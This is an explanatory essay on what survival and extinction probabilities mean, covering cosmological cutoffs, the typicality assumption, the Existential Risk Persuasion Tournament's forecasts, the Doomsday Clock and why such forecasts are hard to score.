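Bousso and colleagues noticed that any simple cutoff falls partway through some people's lives. If many observers look at a watch at one o'clock and again at two, some will have their first look inside the cutoff and their second outside it. If probabilities are defined by counting only what falls inside the cutoff, an observer who sees one o'clock has some chance that time will end before two, even though nothing in local physics would harm them in between.

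Moving the cutoff later doesn't remove the problem. If each life lasts an hour and the number of births doubles every hour, about half of all the people born before any cutoff were born in the last hour before it, and the cutoff interrupts their lives. With the cutoff that Bousso and colleagues discuss most, time has a 50% chance of ending within 3.7 billion years. Another cutoff gives 3.3 billion years. A third implies that time should already have ended, so observation rules that cutoff out.

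Bousso and colleagues use a puzzle from two other cosmologists, Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin, to answer the objection that the cutoff is only a mathematical tool and can't kill anyone. A fair coin toss decides whether your alarm clock is set for a short sleep or an immensely long one. When you fall asleep, the chance of a short sleep is 50%. But most people who wake before the cutoff have slept for a short time, so when you wake you should think a short sleep more likely. Bousso and colleagues argue that your odds can change only if waking gives you new information, which it does only if some sleepers never wake.

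They concede that anyone who finds the conclusion unbelievable can reject one of the assumptions: that inflation is eternal, that a geometric cutoff defines probabilities, or that counting observations gives their chances. The cutoff seems the most likely to be wrong. Cosmologists introduced it to get finite numbers out of an infinite universe, nobody has derived the right one from deeper physics, and one natural choice has already failed. The 3.7-billion-year figure is better understood as a sign that cosmologists have not solved the problem of counting in an infinite universe.

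### Are we typical?

Page assumes that we are typical observers, as do Bousso and colleagues. This is the self-sampling assumption applied to the whole cosmos. Tegmark and Bostrom also need this assumption to treat the Earth's late formation as surprising. Hartle and Srednicki criticize it in *Are We Typical?* (2007) and name Page as their main target.

Hartle and Srednicki imagine two theories about life in the solar system. In one, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and, because Jupiter is so large, greatly outnumber humans. In the other, Jupiter has no such beings. If we must be typical of intelligent beings in the solar system, we can reject the first theory without looking at Jupiter, which Hartle and Srednicki find absurd. They call the mistake the selection fallacy. It treats us as if we had been drawn at random from humans and Jovians together, an assumption that critics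 of the doomsday argument also reject. No such draw took place, so the number of Jovians doesn't affect the probability of our evidence.

Like Neal, they judge a theory by the probability that someone has exactly our data, so observers with different data are irrelevant. Our data are therefore not evidence for a universe that decays early over one full of Boltzmann brains, provided that both contain at least one set of observers with our data.

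Like Neal's method, this rule stops distinguishing between theories in very large universes. Hartle and Srednicki describe a universe that goes through many cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, nearly all of which contain observers, and two equally likely theories. In one theory every cycle is red, and in the other only one is. You see red. Both theories make it almost certain that somebody sees red, so by Hartle and Srednicki's rule they remain equally likely. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) gives a calculation in which the observation counts as yours, and the probability of the theory with a single red cycle falls from 1/2 to 1/1,001. This answer seems more sensible.

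Bousso and two colleagues had made a similar point in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007). Physicists normally reject a theory if a laboratory gets a result that the theory makes extremely improbable. But if the universe contains enough laboratories, one of them is bound to get that result by chance. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, physicists couldn't reject any theory without knowing how many laboratories there are, and building a second laboratory would make the first one's results less conclusive.

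Both sides therefore have an answer that few people would accept, one about Jupiter and the other about laboratories. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) proposes treating typicality as a hypothesis to test alongside the physics, and concludes that we have no good reason to assert it in advance. Repeated experiments give us good reason to assume that our laboratory is typical of similar laboratories, but no comparable reason to assume that we are typical of a class that includes beings who appear briefly in empty space.

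### The last limits

Even if the universe survives, the Earth will not stay habitable. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and as the planet warms, chemical reactions between rain and rock will remove carbon dioxide from the air until plants can no longer live. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that this would take between 900 million and 1.5 billion years. The Sun will later swell into a red giant, and Klaus-Peter Schröder and Robert Smith calculated in 2008 that it will swallow the Earth in about 7.6 billion years.

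A species that faced only ordinary natural hazards would almost certainly die out before the Sun became a danger. At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the lowest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derive, its half-life would be about 600,000 years, and 900 million years is 1,500 half-lives. The Sun will matter to our descendants only if they first greatly reduce their risk of extinction, and by then they may also be able to move elsewhere.

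Leaving the Earth would postpone the end, perhaps for a very long time. In Ćirković's account, if dark energy stays constant, the expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies beyond an event horizon, a boundary past which no signal or traveller can reach them. Star formation will stop, the remains of dead stars will slowly decay, and even black holes will evaporate, leaving only extremely faint radiation. Since the 1850s, physicists have called such a state, in which no useful energy remains, the heat death.

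The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life might go on thinking for ever in a cooling universe, even with a finite store of energy. He assumed that a creature could adapt to any temperature, and that at half the temperature it would think at half the speed and use a quarter of the power. The same amount of thought then takes twice as long but costs half the energy. If the creature keeps halving its temperature and has one century's worth of thoughts at each stage, the energy it needs is

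1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

times the cost of the first century, while the number of centuries it experiences has no limit. Getting rid of waste heat becomes harder in the cold, so Dyson's creatures would also have to hibernate for longer and longer periods. He calculated that a society as complex as ours could last for ever on roughly the energy that the Sun gives off in a few hours.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied to Dyson in 2000, after astronomers had discovered that the expansion is accelerating. Acceleration creates an event horizon, which gives off a faint glow that would keep space from ever cooling below about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Once life cooled to that temperature, each thought would require a minimum amount of energy. The horizon also limits how much matter and energy any civilisation can collect, so the total number of thoughts is finite. They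 argued that Dyson's plan would fail even without the acceleration, because a finite system has a limited number of energy states and eventually can't cool any further. Dyson answered that this holds for life that works like a digital computer, but not necessarily for life that stores information in continuous quantities.

The event horizon argument, like Page's, holds only if dark energy stays constant. In 2025, researchers using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a telescope survey in Arizona that maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy is weakening. If it fades completely, the horizon disappears and the temperature can keep falling, as in the kind of universe Dyson had in mind.

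## What kind of probability a survival estimate is

A stated probability that humanity will survive may be a frequency, the output of a model, the result of treating possibilities as equally likely, or a degree of belief. The physicists Page and Gross both use the mathematics of decay. Page derives a half-life of at most 19 billion years for the universe from an assumption about typical observers, while Gross bases his estimate of about 35 years for civilisation's half-life on his own judgement of world politics.

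### Four kinds of number

| Kind | What the number is | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often similar things have ended | Fossil mammals: up to 1 extinction per 560,000 years for each species | Humanity may not be a typical mammal |
| Model output | The share of calculated histories that end badly | Bologna and Aquino's 10,000 simulated runs | The equations may not describe the world |
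| Indifference | The share of possibilities treated as equally likely | Gott's 5,100 to 7.8 million years | The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities |
| Degree of belief | How confident a person is | Rees's fifty-fifty | It depends on the person |

Some statisticians accept only the first kind. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, contrast these frequentists with Bayesians, for whom a probability is a level of belief that new evidence can change. The rest of this century will happen only once, so a strict frequentist cannot assign a probability to human extinction by 2100. The fossil record shows how often other mammals died out, but applying that rate to humanity requires a judgement about how much we resemble them.

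Many published figures mix these kinds of probability. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of a 0.9% chance per year of nuclear war by false alarm combines counts of past alarms with a uniform prior and a simulation, and the figure doesn't show how much of it came from counting and how much from assumption.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that estimate the chance of a global catastrophe and found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. When they rated the methods, arguments like the doomsday argument scored "very low" on everything except ease of use, and an individual's opinion did little better. The most rigorous methods, such as adapting the large models that climate scientists and epidemiologists use, are too demanding for most small research groups. These ratings are also informal opinions, but they are consistent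 with the record of Bologna and Aquino's equations and of the popular doomsday calculation.

### Rees's even odds

According to Yetman, Rees considered genetic engineering and biological experiments a greater threat than nuclear weapons, and he worried about laboratory accidents and even particle colliders. But he didn't divide the 50% among the dangers behind his fifty-fifty estimate, so a reader can't work out how much the odds would improve if one of them went away.

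Rees has since been clearer about what he expects to survive. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview fifteen years after the book, he said it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", but that we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation. In the Futures Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival*, he said he prefers the phrase "extreme threats" because it doesn't require imagining that everybody dies. These remarks are consistent with his 2003 sentence, which was about civilisation, but other people keep applying that sentence to the species. A podcast summary on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees helped to found, gives "human beings" a 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and Beard and colleagues list his figure among estimates of human extinction.

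The economist Nicholas Stern needed a rate at which to discount the welfare of future generations for his 2006 review of climate change. He allowed for a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would not survive. That compounds to 9.5% a century, which looks like a forecast, but Stern chose the rate for discounting. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that such numbers are easy to misapply.

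### Ord and the tournament

Ord's one in six is easier to examine than Rees's figure because Ord breaks it down by cause. He tells readers not to take the numbers as completely objective, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low.

The largest attempt to collect such beliefs is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median answers for extinction by 2100. The institute also asked 912 college graduates the same question.

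| Who | Event | Total | From AI | From nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| College graduates | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | – |

AI makes up 60% of Ord's total, half of the experts' and almost two-fifths of the superforecasters', although medians for separate questions need not add up to the total. These totals therefore rest largely on opinions about a technology that has never killed a large number of people. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities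 is "really just making a wild guess". Other guesses in the article go as high as 99.99%, and the people making them don't all mean extinction by "doom".

Months of debate changed few minds, and participants who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Any one of these technologies could be dangerous without the others, so the answers probably reflect a general outlook as well as evidence about each danger. The results also depended on who took part. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 6% comes from specialists willing to spend months on the subject,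 and their colleagues might have given a lower figure.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the educated public, but individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule is hard to beat on rare events and slow trends, which many of the questions were about, and it would be right about human extinction in every year before extinction happened.

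The experts had expected technology to move faster than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Average chance given to the results on four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |
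| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since progressed faster than either group thought likely. That is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% somewhat, but it doesn't justify adopting the experts' 3%. The speed of progress is only one premise behind that figure, and a mathematics medal is little evidence of whether a more powerful system would kill everyone. The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about extinction.

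### A medical commission and a clock

In October 2026 a commission set up by The Lancet presented a report on threats to health in this century. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes its co-chair Natalia Kanem as saying that nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". "Non-zero" means only that extinction is possible. The commission had no historical record from which to model the size of the risk, so it relied on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament, from which it took 0.4% and 3% for AI. The extinction figures were four-year-old opinions, although Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, calls the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of a human wipeout this century "based on current data". Someone who already knew the tournament's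 results therefore has no reason to become more worried.

The commission did use models for its other fifteen threats. It measured each by the years of healthy life that policy could still save, calculated as the difference between plausible best and worst futures. For obesity, the figure was 23 billion years. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the results as a "pyramid of threats" with a separate tier for possible extinction, so the pyramid combines model outputs with degrees of belief.

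The Doomsday Clock isn't a probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, has published it since 1947, and a board of experts now decides each year how close to midnight to set it. The Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, and in January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds, the closest ever. That doesn't mean the risk is twelve times higher, because a minute on the Clock doesn't correspond to any amount of risk. The Clock also doesn't cover a stated period of time, and midnight stands for a global catastrophe that the Bulletin doesn't define precisely.

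The Doomsday Clock's setting records whether its board thinks the world has become safer or more dangerous. Comparisons between distant years are doubtful because the board has counted climate change as well as nuclear weapons since 2007. The Clock also moves too slowly to reflect a crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, then moved back to twelve in 1963.

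### Forecasts that nobody can score

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. Carl Sagan remarked that theories about the end of the world can't be tested this way, "at least not more than once". *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's reply to Beard and colleagues, points out that past data can't provide such a test either, because the most severe catastrophes have never happened.

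Scoring forecasts of human extinction would favor the lowest forecast, because anyone alive to compute the scores would be doing so in a world where humanity had survived. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast of 1% extinction by then scores 0.0001, one of 6% scores 0.0036 and one of 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore forecast zero.

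Bets have the same problem, and people have tried to get around it by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky has to repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2030. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who doesn't fear AI might accept the same terms.

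The best reply is to score forecasts of events that would come before a catastrophe. Beard and colleagues suggest prediction markets on near misses, such as a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon or a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. Recording near misses also improves the estimate of the danger. If asteroids of some size hit the Earth at a rate of 0.004 a year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact but may well contain several close passes.

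Precursors can be hard to judge too. Rees offered a bet that by the end of 2020 a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, and the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted it in 2017. The winner depends on whether the virus that causes Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute. The tournament's next large group of answers is due in 2030. If the people who do well on those questions agree about extinction, their agreement will be some evidence about the risk, but no such agreement has appeared so far.

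### What the wording changes

The institute later asked the college graduates about extinction again, this time as odds of "1 in X", after giving them ten examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. With 8.3 billion people alive, 5% corresponds to an average of 415 million deaths and 1 in 15 million to about 550, so the risk can look far worse than the Second World War or like one very bad air crash, depending on how the question is worded.

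Both formats probably influenced the answers. Asking for a percentage encourages people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, and the examples drew attention to very small odds. The second answer is also hard to believe. At the highest extinction rate in the mammal fossil record, a species has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying out over the same period, so the graduates' answer implied that humanity is 2,000 times safer than such a species, even with nuclear weapons. We couldn't make this check if they had answered "extremely unlikely" instead of giving a number. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and may be less influenced by the format, but nobody has shown how much less.

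How a question is asked affects specialists' answers too. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked infectious disease experts about a natural epidemic that would kill a billion people. At first they disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked each of them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, and that expert gave a reason others can examine, which was that public health measures would always stop the outbreak in time.

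A shared method doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that a flu virus altered in a laboratory would escape and cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both teams made their inputs public, so a reader can find the assumptions they disagree on, which isn't possible with Rees's 50% estimate.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls an individual's estimate of AI doom "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that a median of hunches is just another hunch. The evidence doesn't refute this for extinction, but on the tournament's near-term questions the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical participant's, by about one standard deviation.

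### Which decisions need a number

Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses for a probability of catastrophe. An insurer, or a government weighing costs against benefits, needs an accurate figure. Someone choosing which danger to work on first needs only a ranking. People who want to cooperate may need only an upper or lower limit that they all accept. Rowe and Beard argue that Barrett and colleagues' wide range for accidental nuclear war, up to 7% a year, is a reason to give that risk more attention, although officials may take the width as a sign that nothing is known about it.

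Forecasters sometimes disagree even about which risks are greater. The superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction. Ord thinks an engineered disease is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, but that can't explain much of the difference. Almost everyone does put human-made dangers far above natural ones, which is enough to show where most of the effort should go.

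Some decisions hardly depend on the exact figure. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to avoid extinction by AI, and conclude that even a low probability justifies heavy spending on safety. The superforecasters' 1% risk of extinction from all causes implies an expected 83 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. The case for heavy spending would be much weaker at the graduates' 1 in 15 million, so a decision-maker still has to know whether the risk is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

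### Deutsch's objection

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks it is a mistake to estimate humanity's odds of survival. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He criticises Rees's even odds, among other claims. He argues that civilisation's survival depends on what people will discover, and that nobody can give a discovery its proper probability without knowing what it is. He writes that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not consider them unlikely.

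History supports Deutsch on this. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford had been wrong about his own subject, and any survival estimate from that summer would have left out the atomic bomb. But the episode also shows that new knowledge can itself be dangerous. Deutsch is an optimist who thinks people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve, but he doesn't promise they will solve it in time.

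His objection matters more for longer horizons. The weapons, the launch procedures and most of the leaders who will matter in the next five years already exist, so estimating the risk of nuclear war over that period requires little knowledge of future discoveries. An estimate for the year 3000 depends almost entirely on those discoveries. Gross's 2% a year is easier to defend for 2030 than for 2100, but the formula applies the same rate to both.

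A forecaster can also admit ignorance by leaving some of the probability unassigned. Beard and colleagues describe one such method, from the researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel. Evidence that humans adapt well might support a 30% belief that we will survive the next thousand years and a 10% belief that we won't, with the other 60% committed to neither. In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013), Tonn and Stiefel surveyed existing estimates and found none that rested on a rigorous method. Seven years later, Beard and colleagues reported that nobody had yet applied Tonn and Stiefel's method well.

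### Warnings that change the odds

Gross publicises his 2% forecast so that governments will reduce the risk. If they do, the figure will look too high in hindsight. Something like this may have happened before. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists warned of nuclear winter, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that their models had been a great stimulus to act. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War had many other causes.

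A forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose the yearly risk of war would be 2% if nobody said anything, and that every percentage point a famous physicist announces frightens governments into cutting it by a quarter of a point. Announcing p per cent then produces a risk of

2 − p/4.

If the physicist announces 2%, the risk falls to 1.5% and the announcement is wrong. The announced percentage p is right only if p equals 2 − p/4, which gives 1.6%. In practice nobody knows how strongly governments would react, and their reaction could raise the risk instead. A frightened country may build more weapons, and people who believe disaster is nearly certain may stop trying to prevent it, like the person in Thorstad's example who faces a 20% risk of death every day for a year.

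A forecast should state which policies it assumes. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", in which people go on reducing the risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates the danger because it ignores new laws and technology, but they acknowledge that economic growth could make the world more fragile. Ord's estimate of one in six takes into account his expectation that humanity will respond to the threat. Without that response, he would put the risk at about one in three. The difference between the two figures is more useful to a government than either alone. Gross makes a similar comparison when he says how a 0.1% risk would change the half-life, but he usually gives the 2% figure without stating what it depends on.

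### What a physicist's training adds

Gross's argument has four steps: the yearly chance of war, the rule for compounding it, the effects of the weapons, and the fate of the survivors. Physicists have authority on the third. During the Second World War, physicists on the atomic bomb project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, which nobody without their training could have done. Physicists have the same authority on vacuum decay and the life of the Sun.

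Compounding the risk over time takes only school mathematics, and a physicist's habits may even do harm here. An atom's chance of decaying doesn't depend on its history or on other atoms, whereas governments react to each other and learn from crises. The survivors' fate depends mainly on farming, trade and disease.

The yearly chance of war contributes most to Gross's result, and it depends on governments, armies and accidents. Specialists in those subjects have not been shown to be good at estimating it either, since the tournament's experts did no better than the generalists on near-term questions, but they have thought about it for longer. Beard and colleagues observe that the media and policymakers often receive a famous academic's estimate well, and that people seem readier to accept one well-known person's judgement than a collective judgement that includes it. Gross's 2% was reported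 around the world in April 2026, but far fewer people have heard of the 110 nuclear experts' median estimate, which is about an eighth of that.
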